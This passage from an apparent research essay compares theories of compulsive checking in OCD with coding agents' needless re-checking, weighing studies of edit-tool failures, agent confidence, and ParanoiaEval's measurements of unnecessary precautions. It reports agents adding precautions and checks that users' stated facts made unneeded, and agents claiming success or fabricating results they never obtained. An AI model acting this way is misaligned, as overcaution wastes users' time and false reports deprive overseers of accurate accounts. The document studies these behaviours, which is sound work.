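
To apply either account to agents, we need to know how often their actions fail. An edit may not change the file as the agent intended, or it may make the intended change and still be the wrong fix. Re-reading the file can reveal the first problem, but finding the second usually takes a test.

Some tools make the first problem common. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) applied 640 edits to 224 Python files, with the correct result of each edit set in advance. Edits that gave their location by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files when the file had shifted by a single line. Edits that replaced a whole function by name replaced the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because several functions shared a name.

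Edits that quote the exact code to be replaced did much better. When the quoted code didn't match the file, the edit failed with a visible error. None of these edits silently changed the wrong place, as long as the tool refused to edit when the quoted code appeared more than once. If the tool changed the first match instead, about 2% of them went wrong without warning. Althoubi generated the edits and the shifts in the files artificially, so the figures show how each format fails but don't measure how often agents make such mistakes.

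These rates determine whether re-reading is worthwhile. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that submitting an error carries a penalty of 100 and a check carries a penalty of 3, and that re-reading always reveals a misplaced edit. Re-reading is worth 12.7 after an edit by function name, so the agent should do it. It is worth about 2 after an edit that changes the first match, slightly too little to justify the check. It is worth almost nothing after an exact replacement that rejects unclear matches and reports success. An agent that re-reads after every edit would be careful with one tool and wasteful with another, even if its behaviour looked the same in both transcripts.

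Agents seem to respond to this difference. In the transcripts, they re-read code near an edit much less often when the editing tool displayed the updated code. Hu and colleagues also link poor feedback from shell commands to agents writing their own editing scripts. But the two harnesses in the transcripts differed in other ways too, such as whether they showed line numbers. A cleaner experiment would be to make mini-swe-agent report the changed lines after each edit, change nothing else, and count the re-reads again.

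A tool can also report failure when the action has succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies cases where the agent receives an error or a timeout even though the action took effect, so trying again may carry it out twice. In the paper, reliability improved when software checked whether the intended result was already in place before allowing a retry. Checking is much better than repeating when the action is a payment, which could be expensive to send twice, whereas washing clean hands again in the simulated kitchen does little harm.

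### Whether agents doubt more than their tools justify

An agent doubts its actions too much if it estimates their chance of success below the true rate. The evidence on confidence mostly suggests that agents overestimate this chance.

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, asked agents built on four models to write code that produces mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets, from written specifications. Software then measured each part exactly. In one condition, the agent wrote the code in a single attempt, without running it, and stated how confident it was that the part met every requirement:

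| Model | Average stated confidence | Attempts that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 36% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 85% |

Agents claimed to have finished in 98% of these attempts. In 14.1%, the agent claimed success and the code produced a valid but incorrect part. This rate fell to 3.2% when agents could run their code and had to see measurements of the final version before the harness accepted a claim of success.

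Requiring agents to see the measurements mattered more than providing them. In a further comparison, agents received the same measurements, but the harness no longer required them to see those for the final version. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14 in 156 attempts. Agents that doubted their own work would have waited for the measurements without being required to. The study has only 13 tasks, and an engineer who regraded a sample of the parts disagreed with some of the verdicts, mostly on one ambiguous specification. Neither problem is large enough to suggest that the two weaker models were excessively doubtful rather than overconfident.

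Rodrigues and colleagues cite a study by Kaddour and colleagues in which agents' predicted and actual success on software tasks differed by up to 55 percentage points. Agents were no better at telling successes from failures when they reviewed the finished work than when they predicted the outcome beforehand. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) studied agents whose tools returned faults such as a locked database or a truncated result. In 6 to 26% of these runs, the agent confidently reported a result it had never obtained.

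None of these studies shows how confident agents are in a single edit. An agent could be overconfident about the whole task and still doubt that one command worked. Its stated confidence may also have little to do with what makes it check. So agents may doubt particular actions excessively, but there is no good evidence yet that they do.

Even if agents had this doubt, it would explain only some of their checking. An agent that badly underestimates its editing tool's reliability has a reason to read the file once after each edit. Reading a file is nearly always accurate, so that one check should show whether the edit went through. If the agent also doubts that the edit was the right fix, it has a reason to run a test, but rerunning a deterministic test that has passed gives no new evidence about the same code. The simulated cooks had reason to check repeatedly because their checks were unreliable,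 so each one added evidence.

The rerun in the opening case fits especially badly, because the agent hadn't changed any code and so had no edit to doubt.

Some precautions in *ParanoiaEval*, such as backups, are meant to prevent harm, so they are closer to repeated washing than to checking. Even the first safeguard was unnecessary in those tasks, so an agent that added it was more likely exaggerating the danger or overlooking the evidence against it than doubting whether a safeguard had worked. Such doubt could still lead an agent to add a second safeguard.

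### Measuring an agent's doubt

Researchers could measure this doubt by comparing an agent's estimate after each edit with the true success rate. They would fix the correct result of each edit in advance, as Althoubi did, and pause the agent just after the tool replied. They would then ask the agent, in a copy of the run, for the probability that the file now contained the intended change, so that the question couldn't influence what the agent did next in the original. If 980 of 1,000 edits had worked, an average answer of 97% would be about right, while an average of 80% would mean the agent had far too little confidence in its edits.

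Researchers could also estimate how often the agent expects edits to fail from its choices, without relying on what it writes. They could charge for each look at the file and raise the price until the agent stopped looking. If an error still costs 100, an agent that pays 2 for a look but won't pay 3 is acting as if between 2 and 3% of edits fail. This only works if the agent weighs the price against the risk. If it keeps looking at any price, its behaviour doesn't reveal a belief about edits, and something else is probably causing the checks.

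An agent's doubt should also shrink with experience. Suppose an agent starts with no idea how reliable its editing tool is and sees 50 edits in a row succeed. A standard Bayesian estimate puts the chance of the next edit succeeding at 51/52, or about 98%. The agent should therefore re-read its edits less often as a run goes on, unless the tool starts to fail or later edits are riskier. Researchers could look for this decline in transcripts they already have. If an agent re-reads just as often after the fiftieth successful edit as after the first, it may be like the simulated cooks, whose beliefs never change, or it may not be using a belief about reliability at all.

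Researchers could separate doubt about actions from uncertainty about transitions by varying what happens between an edit and the next opportunity to check. In some runs, the agent would confirm an edit and then spend ten steps on unrelated reading, in a workspace where no other program could change the file. After those ten steps, doubt about the edit gives the agent no reason to look again, but uncertainty about transitions does, and that reason should get stronger as the delay gets longer. Researchers would have to repeat the file's contents just before the agent's next choice, so that it wouldn't look again simply because it had lost track of them.

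Researchers could also tell the agent that someone else had made the edit. If its doubt is specifically about its own actions, it should check that edit less often than an identical one of its own. People might reasonably check a stranger's work more carefully than their own, so a clear result in the predicted direction would be more informative.

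## Habit and goal-directed control

According to the habit account, compulsive checking doesn't need a reason, such as distrust of a memory or doubt that washing works. A person checks the stove because they have walked into the kitchen, even if they know that checking is pointless. An agent with the same fault would run a test because it had just finished an edit, whether or not the result could be informative.

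### Two kinds of control

An action is goal-directed if it depends on what the person expects it to bring about and how much they currently want that outcome. A habit is a response that a cue triggers regardless of how much the person currently wants the outcome. The two can look identical. Someone who washes their hands in the kitchen may want clean hands for cooking, or may have come in for their keys and washed without thinking.

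Researchers distinguish habits from goal-directed actions with a test called outcome devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the researchers make the pellets worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat as many as it likes or by pairing them with nausea. They then return it to the lever and count its presses without delivering any pellets. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now produces something worthless, and the test would measure that new learning.

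A rat that now presses less must have known that pressing produces pellets and taken into account that it no longer wants them. If it presses as much as before, its behaviour counts as a habit. Rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after long training.

### Patients who kept responding for worthless outcomes

*Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning* (2011) used this test with people with OCD. Twenty-one patients and 30 healthy volunteers saw boxes on a screen, each with a fruit pictured on the door, and learned by trial and error whether the left or right key opened each box. A correct press revealed a fruit inside and earned points. The patients learned the correct keys about as well as the volunteers.

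The researchers then announced that two of the six fruits inside the boxes would lose points. Each closed box appeared for one second, and participants had to open only those with valuable fruit. They got no feedback until the end. Twenty people from each group took this part of the test. Everyone also answered questions about which key opened each box and which fruit was inside.

| | Patients | Healthy volunteers |
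|---|---|---|
| Responded when the fruit was still valuable | 77% | 72% |
| Responded when the fruit was worthless | 64% | 40% |
| Knowledge of the correct keys (out of 2) | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Knowledge of the fruit inside (out of 2) | 0.78 | 1.43 |

Patients with more severe symptoms distinguished less between valuable and worthless fruit, with a correlation of −0.56.

The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation than habit. Patients knew which key to press but often didn't know which fruit was in the box, so they couldn't tell when to hold back because the fruit was worthless. Patients who knew more about the fruits also made fewer of these slips. One patient, who had compulsions to order, count and check, said his "hands knew what to do" with the keys, but he found the fruits much harder to learn. The researchers conclude that goal-directed control was weak and state explicitly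 that their data do not imply exaggerated habit formation. Nineteen of the 21 patients were taking medication, which may also have affected the results.

A person checking the stove usually knows what the check is for, so poor knowledge of outcomes can't fully explain compulsive checking. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment closer to this case. It used contingency degradation, which weakens the link between an action and its outcome without changing the outcome's value. Pickenhan and Milton report that patients recognised that their actions now had less effect but had trouble adjusting their behaviour.

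The fruit-box researchers also suggest why protective acts might turn into habits so easily. Washing is meant to prevent something bad, which almost never happens, so almost every wash seems to succeed and brings relief. They think patients may lose sight of an action's direct result but still respond to broad goals such as relief. Geana and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, that patients gain certainty about the small goal but fail to apply it to the larger one.

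### The two-step task

The two-step task measures goal-directed control without making any outcome worthless. In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) used it to test large groups of people online.

On each turn, a player chooses between a left and a right picture. The left picture leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and an orange screen 30% of the time, and the right picture reverses these odds. On the second screen, the player chooses between two more pictures, each of which may pay out a coin. These pictures' chances of paying out change slowly over 200 turns, so the player has to keep learning.

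One way to play is to store a value for each of the first two pictures and adjust it after every turn:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value),

where the reward is 1 for a coin and 0 for nothing, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. This is called model-free learning, because it uses no model of which picture leads where. A model-based player works the values out from that knowledge instead:

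value of left = 0.7 × (chance of a coin on blue) + 0.3 × (chance of a coin on orange),

using the better picture on each screen.

The two methods disagree after an unusual turn. Suppose a player puts the chance of a coin at 0.6 on blue and 0.3 on orange. Left is then worth 0.51 and right 0.39, so the player picks left. This time left leads to orange, where the player wins a coin. With α at 0.5, the estimate for orange rises to 0.65. A model-based player now values right at 0.635 and left at 0.615, and switches to right because it is the usual way to reach orange. A model-free player raises the value of left because it led to a coin, and chooses left again. Researchers can therefore estimate how model-based someone is from how often they switch after a win like this one.

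Among the 548 people in the first experiment by Gillan and colleagues, model-based learning was 14% lower for each standard deviation increase in obsessive-compulsive symptoms. The second experiment, with 1,413 people, replicated this link and found similar links for eating disorders, alcohol problems and impulsivity, but not for depression or anxiety. The researchers then grouped the 209 questionnaire items by how people's answers varied together. One group combined compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts, and model-based learning was 17% lower for each standard deviation increase in scores on that group.

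The link between weaker goal-directed control and compulsivity is fairly well established but loose. Age complicates it, because older participants were less model-based but had fewer symptoms. The link also seems to concern compulsivity in general more than OCD. *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* (2019) tested 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Weaker goal-directed planning was associated with higher self-reported compulsivity, but not with an OCD diagnosis. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025) also cites reduced goal-directed control in alcohol use disorder, binge-eating disorder and gambling disorder.

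Model-free learning in this task had no link with any of the symptoms. This doesn't rule out unusually strong habits, because the task's measure of model-free learning also doesn't predict how people do on devaluation tests, so it probably doesn't measure habit.

### Weak control or strong habit

Rigoux and colleagues point out that the habit account has two versions. In one, people with OCD form links between cues and responses that are too strong. In the other, their habits are ordinary, but their goal-directed control is too weak to override them. A devaluation test can't distinguish the two, because either fault would make a person keep responding after the outcome has lost its value.

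De Wit and colleagues wanted to strengthen habits on purpose, by training healthy people for longer. A 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues had reported that people kept pressing a key for a snack they were sick of after three days of training but not after one. Its longer-trained group had only 15 people. De Wit and colleagues made five attempts of their own, and the last two repeated the 2009 experiment closely:

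| Task | People | Amount of training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Pressing keys for coins, some later worthless | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

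None of the experiments showed that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In the shock experiment, for example, the researchers disconnected the electrode on one wrist, and both groups largely stopped pressing the pedal for that side. The two avoidance experiments were statistically inconclusive, but the data from the other three favoured no effect of training by about four to one.

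These failures change how we should interpret the experiments with patients, who had failed the same kinds of test after fairly little training. If much more training doesn't make healthy people fail, unusually strong habits are unlikely to explain the patients' failures, and weak goal-directed control is a better explanation. In an earlier study with the shock task, patients did as well as healthy volunteers after three trials per cue but worse after 30 more. De Wit and colleagues suggest that both groups may have formed habits, but only the healthy volunteers could override them.

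But the failures also show a weakness in the tests. A test that doesn't detect habits that thousands of key presses should have strengthened could also miss strong habits in patients. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with the other standard test. So the experiments support weak goal-directed control, but they don't rule out strong habits.

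Longer training can produce habits in people under some conditions. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) produced them using a phone game that people played in daily life instead of a laboratory. But the people who played most keenly, and so had the most training and rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed, so repetition alone doesn't seem to determine who forms a habit.

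Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that goal-directed control is weak in obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* linked patients' excessive habits to extra activity in the caudate nucleus, a region involved in goal-directed behaviour. A commentary, *Failure Modes of the Will*, notes that researchers associate habits more with the putamen, a neighbouring region, and says the caudate activity can reasonably be interpreted as a futile effort to overcome habits. However, extra activity doesn't directly show what a region was doing.

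*Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2024) tested the strong-habit version more directly by having patients and healthy volunteers practise sequences of movements on a phone every day for a month. The sequences became automatic at a similar rate in both groups, and both groups adjusted their choices when the money at stake changed. When the choice depended on physical effort, however, patients clearly preferred the familiar sequences, unlike the volunteers. The researchers suggest that patients may value familiar actions in themselves. If so, repeating them is goal-directed in the technical sense, although it looks like habit.

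Overall, the evidence favours the view that weak goal-directed control lets ordinary habits take over. The review *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* takes a similar position. However, patients may have stronger habits in daily life than a short laboratory experiment can create, and *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (2026) reports habitual features in compulsivity outside the laboratory.

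### What it would mean to devalue a check

To apply the test to an agent, we need to identify the outcome of a check, which is most naturally information about whether the work contains an error. If that information becomes nearly worthless, so does the check, even though the agent can still run it and get a result.

*ParanoiaEval* comes close to such a test, although its authors designed it to study how agents handle risk. Each of its tasks turns on one fact of four possible kinds:

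- The failure can't happen, so p is zero. A project that runs only on recent versions of Python doesn't need protection against older ones.
- Someone else is responsible for catching the failure, so the agent's own check adds little. Many projects use continuous integration, a service that runs all the tests automatically on every proposed change.
- The user has stated how much checking is enough, such as one run of one test file.
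- The user has accepted the risk or settled the question, for instance by saying that a version number is final.

The parallel with laboratory experiments is imperfect. Psychologists train the response themselves, so they know which reward it used to produce. Nobody outside the companies that train these models can say which reward reinforced checking during training. It may have been a high score for finished code, with the information gained from checking only a means to that score. The facts in *ParanoiaEval* also concern precautions other than checks.

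### ParanoiaEval in detail

The researchers studied 18,922 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents for ordinary work and identified 44 recurring situations in which the agents took needless precautions. They recreated these situations in 50 open-source projects to make 200 pairs of tasks, 50 for each kind of fact. The two tasks in a pair are identical except that one contains the fact and the other removes or reverses it. The fact is always a statement about the world, such as "this is the final version", and never an order such as "do not add checks".

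Eight models attempted every task three times, for a total of 9,600 runs. The four Claude models ran in Claude Code and the four GPT models in Codex. A program tested whether the agent had completed the task, and a judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol decided whether the agent had done work that the fact made unnecessary. The judge agreed with human experts on 96.5% of 200 runs it hadn't seen before. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under test, its judgments could have been biased towards itself or related models, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 rejudge 3,200 of the runs. The two judges' rates differed by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model, with no sign that either favoured particular models.

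When the fact was present, the share of runs with unnecessary work ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. More capable models did not reliably do less unnecessary work. Of the runs with unnecessary work, 92.7% still completed the task, so most of the problem would not show up in a score based on success.

A low rate doesn't prove that an agent used the fact, because it may seldom take precautions anyway. The researchers therefore also calculated

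evidence responsiveness = 1 − (rate with the fact / rate without it).

This is the study's closest measure to a devaluation score. It was lowest for Opus 5, at 25.4%, because the rate of unnecessary work fell only from 78.7% to 58.7% when the fact was present. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score, 65.5%, because its rate fell from 51.3% to 17.7%. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of unnecessary work, mainly because it did such work in only 30% of runs even without the fact.

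Twenty experienced developers then rated 800 successful runs, without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. Their average satisfaction was 2.58 out of 5 for runs with unnecessary work and 3.85 for the others. They would have accepted the output unchanged in 38% of the runs with unnecessary work and 78% of the others. Small additions lowered satisfaction by 0.80 points and larger ones by 1.65. Every run had completed its task, so these differences reflect how the agent worked and what it added.

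The four kinds of fact had very different effects:

| What the fact establishes | Where it usually appears | Rate without the fact | Rate with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure can't happen | Project files | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone else is responsible | Project files | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| How much checking is enough | User's instruction | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | User's instruction | 54.0% | 19.3% |

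The third column counts work that the fact would have made unnecessary, because the judge held both tasks in a pair to the same standard. That work was often reasonable without the fact, so the column does not show how often agents made a mistake.

### When the user says how much is enough

In one pair, GPT-5.6 Terra had to find out whether a project's tests passed. When the instruction said that running one named file "is all that is needed", the agent ran the file and reported within about ten seconds that 69 tests had passed. Without that sentence, it ran every test in the project, which took about 45 seconds and produced 86 errors from optional components that weren't properly installed.

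This counts against habit. If finishing a task or seeing a test file triggered checking regardless of its value, a one-sentence instruction shouldn't remove so much of it. The patients with the fruit boxes had also been told which fruits were now worthless, but they still pressed for many of them. Agents have an easier task, though, because they don't have to respond within a second.

However, the sentence about the test file works much like an order, even though it is phrased as a fact. An agent trained to follow instructions could obey it without considering what more tests would reveal. In the fruit-box task, participants had to infer from the boxes' contents which ones to leave closed. Agents' responses to stated limits therefore show that their checking is flexible, but not that they adjust it by weighing what a check is worth. Tasks that leave the agent to infer how much checking is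 enough, like some of those in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, are closer to the human test.

The remaining 26.4% might include habits, as well as agents that misread the limit or thought it unwise. Healthy volunteers pressed for worthless fruit 40% of the time, so some continued responding isn't a sign of a fault.

### When someone else does the check

The distinction between an agent's environment and its instruction matters for the second kind of fact, that someone else is responsible for the check. Agents made the check in 21.8% of runs when nobody else was responsible for it and in 20.9% when somebody was, a difference well within chance. If this fact had reduced the rate by the same proportion as a stated limit did, the rate would have fallen to about 7%. Three of the eight models checked slightly more often when someone else was responsible. Agents kept making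 the check after it had lost most of its value, which looks like a failed devaluation test.

That interpretation holds only if the agents knew the fact. In one task, an agent had to change a single line in a program that loads settings. One version of the project had a continuous integration service that ran the full tests on three operating systems and six versions of Python. In the other, the researchers had deleted the files that set up this service. An agent can fix the line without opening those files. Two experts had confirmed that agents would come across the deciding fact in each task, but an agent could see a folder in a list without considering what it means for its own tests. De Wit and colleagues questioned the people in their avoidance experiments afterwards and found that all of them knew which cue had signalled which shock or noise. Without a similar test of what the agents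 knew, we can't distinguish habit from ignorance, just as we can't for patients who didn't know what was in the boxes.

*ParanoiaEval* gives the location of the facts as a possible explanation. All 100 facts about limits and accepted risks appeared in the user's instruction, where the agent was certain to read them. Of the other 100, 89 appeared in the project's files. Both kinds of fact in the instruction had large effects, and both kinds that were mostly in the files had small ones, as we would expect if location mattered most.

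In another pair from the study, GPT-5.6 Luna had to correct how a program built certain web addresses. When the user added "I will add the tests myself", it made the correction, ran the existing tests once and wrote no new ones. Without that sentence, it wrote a new test. Here the agent did respond to the fact that someone else would do the work, which was stated in the instruction. The researchers class this as an accepted risk because the user, not a third party, keeps the responsibility. They chose this pair as an illustration, so it is weak evidence, but it fits an explanation based on where the information appears better than one based on habit.

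The duplicated checks may still have had some value, because continuous integration finds errors only after the agent has handed in its work, and a failed run there takes time to deal with. In the earlier worked example, the agent's test finds an error 8% of the time. If the service catches every error but each failure there means a loss of 10, the agent's test saves 0.8 on average, which is less than the 3 it takes to run. If each failure means a loss of 40, the test saves 3.2 and the agent should run it. Developers mostly seem to have thought the duplication wasn't worthwhile, since they rated those runs 1.20 points lower than runs without it.

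One model also accounts for much of this result. Opus 5 duplicated someone else's work in 59.3% of runs when the fact was present, while the other seven models averaged about 15%. Most models had little of this behaviour to reduce. Opus 5 comes closest to showing something like a habit, because it duplicated work at almost the same high rate in both versions. Yet it cut its extra work by about 42% when the user stated a limit, so it could do less in some circumstances.

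Weak goal-directed control fits these results better than strong habit does. An agent given a stated limit doesn't have to work out how much checking is enough. To benefit from a continuous integration file, it has to infer that the service will run the tests and would catch the same errors, so its own full run would add little. A model-based player in the two-step task has to connect actions and consequences in a similar way. An agent that often failed to do this would respond well to limits but poorly to facts about its surroundings, even if its checking had not become automatic.

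To find out, researchers could put the same fact in both places, as *ParanoiaEval* suggests. If agents stopped duplicating tests once the instruction mentioned continuous integration, they had overlooked the fact or given it too little weight. If they correctly explained that their own run would add nothing and then ran the tests anyway, habit would become a serious possibility. The reasons an agent writes down for a check wouldn't show whether habit caused it. Some proponents of the habit account think that obsessions can arise as a person's explanation for an urge they already have, and an agent's stated reasons could arise in the same way.

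### Why a learned disposition is not yet a habit

Psychologists define a habit partly by how the behaviour arose, so even an agent that clearly failed such a test might not have one. A rat first presses the lever because it wants the pellets, but after enough repetition and reward, it presses whether or not it wants them. To call an agent's checking a habit, we would need evidence of a similar change.

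Developers normally stop adjusting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, before people use it. An agent can therefore run a test a hundred times without strengthening any link in its weights between finishing an edit and testing. The repeated commands in its context may make another repetition more likely, but unlike a rat's habit, which persists from day to day, that effect is gone when a new conversation starts.

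"Disposition" is a more suitable term. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) use it in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* for what a machine does when its abilities are intact. An agent that can stop after one test but tends to run two has a disposition to recheck. If the tendency persists in a fresh conversation with nothing carried over, it comes from the weights or from text that the harness supplies every time.

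A disposition can also arise differently from a habit. A model may have learned to retest by imitating written examples of careful programmers, or because runs with extra tests earned high scores during reward training. Schulz and Scheuber call the first route "description" and the second "consequences". Only the second resembles how the rat learned, though the finished model's behaviour may look the same either way.

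Learning from reward isn't enough to make a behavior a habit, since rats given moderate training have also learned from reward and are still goal-directed. To establish that a model's checking is a habit, researchers would have to show that it once depended on the value of its outcome and stopped depending on it as training continued. They could do this, for example, by running a devaluation experiment on copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

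Habit can't be inferred from the training method, because the way a model learned doesn't determine how it chooses afterwards. Reward training often works in a model-free way, making the actions in a successful run more likely without identifying which of them helped. But a model-free value changes only through further experience of reward, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra ran far fewer tests as soon as its instruction included one more sentence.

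## Confidence that does not govern action

A person can be sure that the door is locked and still go back to try the handle. Theories based on memory distrust or doubt about actions attribute repeated checking to a lack of confidence. Another theory is that people with OCD are often confident enough to stop, but their confidence doesn't control what they do.

The two faults need different remedies. In the worked example, another test stops being worthwhile once the chance of an error drops below 3.75%. Someone who wrongly puts that chance at 10% has a reason to keep testing, and better evidence should make them stop. More evidence shouldn't help someone who already puts the chance correctly at 2.2% and keeps testing anyway. Habit could be one cause of this second fault, but the account doesn't require a cue that triggers the check.

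### Catching particles

*Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* (Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues, 2017) measured confidence and action separately in 24 patients and 25 healthy volunteers. On each of 300 trials, players placed a bucket on the edge of a circle to catch a particle that would fly out from the centre. Before the particle appeared, they rated their confidence of catching it from 1 to 100. The particles landed with some random scatter around one spot, which had a 12.5% chance of jumping elsewhere on each trial.

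A good player moves the bucket a long way after a jump and then less and less, because each new landing adds less to what the player knows. The researchers measured this with

learning rate = distance the bucket moved / distance between the particle and the bucket's centre.

If a particle lands 20 degrees from the bucket and the player moves the bucket 10 degrees towards it, the learning rate is 0.5. A player with a learning rate of 1 moves the bucket all the way to the latest particle and ignores the earlier ones.

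Patients had an average learning rate of 0.52, compared with 0.31 for the volunteers, and they moved the bucket more than the volunteers did after both small and large errors. Yet their confidence fell after a jump and recovered over the next few trials just as the volunteers' did. They seemed to know when the landing spot was well established, but they kept moving the bucket in response to individual particles. Changes in confidence also predicted bucket movements less well in patients (a slope of 0.05, compared with 0.12), and least well in those with severe symptoms.

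This is some of the best evidence for the account, but doubt remains a possible explanation. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings around that person's own average before comparing the groups, so a patient whose confidence moved between 30 and 50 would look the same as a volunteer whose confidence moved between 60 and 80. The result shows that patients' confidence rose and fell at the right times, but not that it was high enough. Moving a bucket also differs from checking because it gives the player no new information.

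Marzuki, Vaghi and colleagues gave the task to 27 adolescents with OCD and 46 without it in *Atypical action updating in a dynamic environment associated with adolescent obsessive–compulsive disorder* (2022). The adolescents with OCD also moved the bucket too much, especially after small errors. But confidence and action were about equally linked in the two groups, with slopes of 0.044 and 0.053. The healthy adolescents' slope was about as low as the adult patients' slope in the 2017 study. If the figures are comparable, a weak link between confidence and action isn't enough to make someone compulsive.

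### Where the gap lies

A weak link between confidence and action can come from a fault in either. In *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity*, Seow and Gillan (2020) ran the bucket task online with 437 people and found the fault in confidence. People with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms again showed a weaker link, but so did people with more symptoms of depression, alcohol problems or eating disorders. When the researchers grouped the questionnaire items as Gillan and colleagues had, only the dimension that combined compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts predicted a weaker link. The link was about 18% weaker for each standard deviation increase on that dimension.

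People who scored high on this dimension moved the bucket normally, but their confidence was about 7 points higher for each standard deviation increase in score and responded too little to jumps, uncertainty and successful catches. The patients in the 2017 study had shown nearly the reverse, since their confidence followed the evidence but their actions didn't. Seow and Gillan suggest that anxiety and depression, which many patients also have, could hide overconfidence, because people who scored high on those symptoms were less confident.

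The measure itself may be part of the problem. In *Consistency within change*, Loosen, Seow and Hauser (2024) had 330 people do the task online and retested 219 of them about 81 days later. The link between confidence and action was fairly consistent within a session, but its reliability between sessions was only 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The link was not associated with obsessive-compulsive symptoms (a correlation of −0.004), and neither were average confidence or learning rate.

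Low reliability makes real correlations look smaller, but it probably doesn't explain a result so close to zero. A true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.2, which is usually detectable in a sample of 219 people. The study took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have changed people's symptoms, but the result was the same without the items most affected.

*Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (Boldt, Fox and colleagues, 2025) looked for the gap between confidence and action in a different task. 600 people dragged circles off a screen and had to remember which edge certain circles went to. Each correct circle earned 10 points from memory, or between 2 and 9 points with reminders. Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders should use reminders whenever a correct circle with reminders earns more than 6 points.

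A reminder works somewhat like a check planned in advance, so the researchers expected compulsive people to use more reminders. They used fewer, and their overconfidence in their memory explained part of the difference. Confidence predicted reminder use equally well in compulsive people and others, though the researchers warn that the sample may have been too small to detect a weaker link in compulsive people. Participants rated their confidence only once, before they learned about reminders, so the study can compare more and less confident people but can't show whether a person's choices follow their confidence from moment to moment.

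The moving-dots experiment resembles checking more closely. Baptista and colleagues also measured how well each volunteer's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Volunteers with more accurate ratings matched their replays more closely to the difficulty of the dots, which suggests that confidence normally does guide checking. So did those with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms, contrary to what the account would predict. With only 28 volunteers, all healthy, the experiment is weak evidence about patients.

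More recent work with patients again suggests low confidence. In *The metacognitive paradox of OCD*, Loosen, Zaboski and colleagues (2025) had 29 patients and 29 healthy volunteers look for a hidden rule, such as a rewarded colour or shape, that changed without warning. The participants rated their confidence in each choice before learning whether it was right.

| Difficulty | Patients: correct | Volunteers: correct | Patients: confidence | Volunteers: confidence |
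|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 81% | 82% | 69 | 75 |
| Level 2 | 74% | 74% | 63 | 73 |
| Level 3 | 57% | 53% | 41 | 58 |

Patients were less confident than the volunteers at every level, although the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. But the patients' confidence rose more after a correct choice, fell more after a wrong one, and followed an ideal learner's certainty more closely. So patients' confidence can be too low on average and still respond well to evidence. The rescaled ratings in the bucket task could not have shown a constant shortfall like this.

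These results also make it risky to draw conclusions about patients from studies of compulsive people in the general population. In *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals*, Hoven, Rouault and colleagues (2023) point out that patients tend to be underconfident, while highly compulsive people without a diagnosis tend to be overconfident or no different from others. The overconfidence found in online studies may therefore have little to do with why patients check.

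In patients, the claim that well-founded confidence fails to govern action rests mainly on the 24 adults tested in 2017. The adolescents also moved the bucket too much, but the link between their confidence and their actions was not weaker. Overreaction to the latest evidence is therefore better supported than a general separation between knowing and acting.

### A missing sense of completion

If patients do know enough to stop, something other than knowledge must normally end a check. *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder as a Disturbance of Security Motivation* (Szechtman and Woody, 2004) proposes that it is a feeling of having finished, which it calls yedasentience. In this theory, possible danger activates a motivation to take precautions, and the feeling switches that motivation off. People with OCD can see that their hands are clean, but they don't get the feeling.

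The theory gives a reason why stopping would depend on a feeling. Nobody can see that every possible source of infection has gone, the way someone escaping from a dog can see that the dog has gone, so the brain has to supply its own signal to stop. This fits how many patients describe their compulsions. One said, "I can't convince myself that I've finished what I'm doing."

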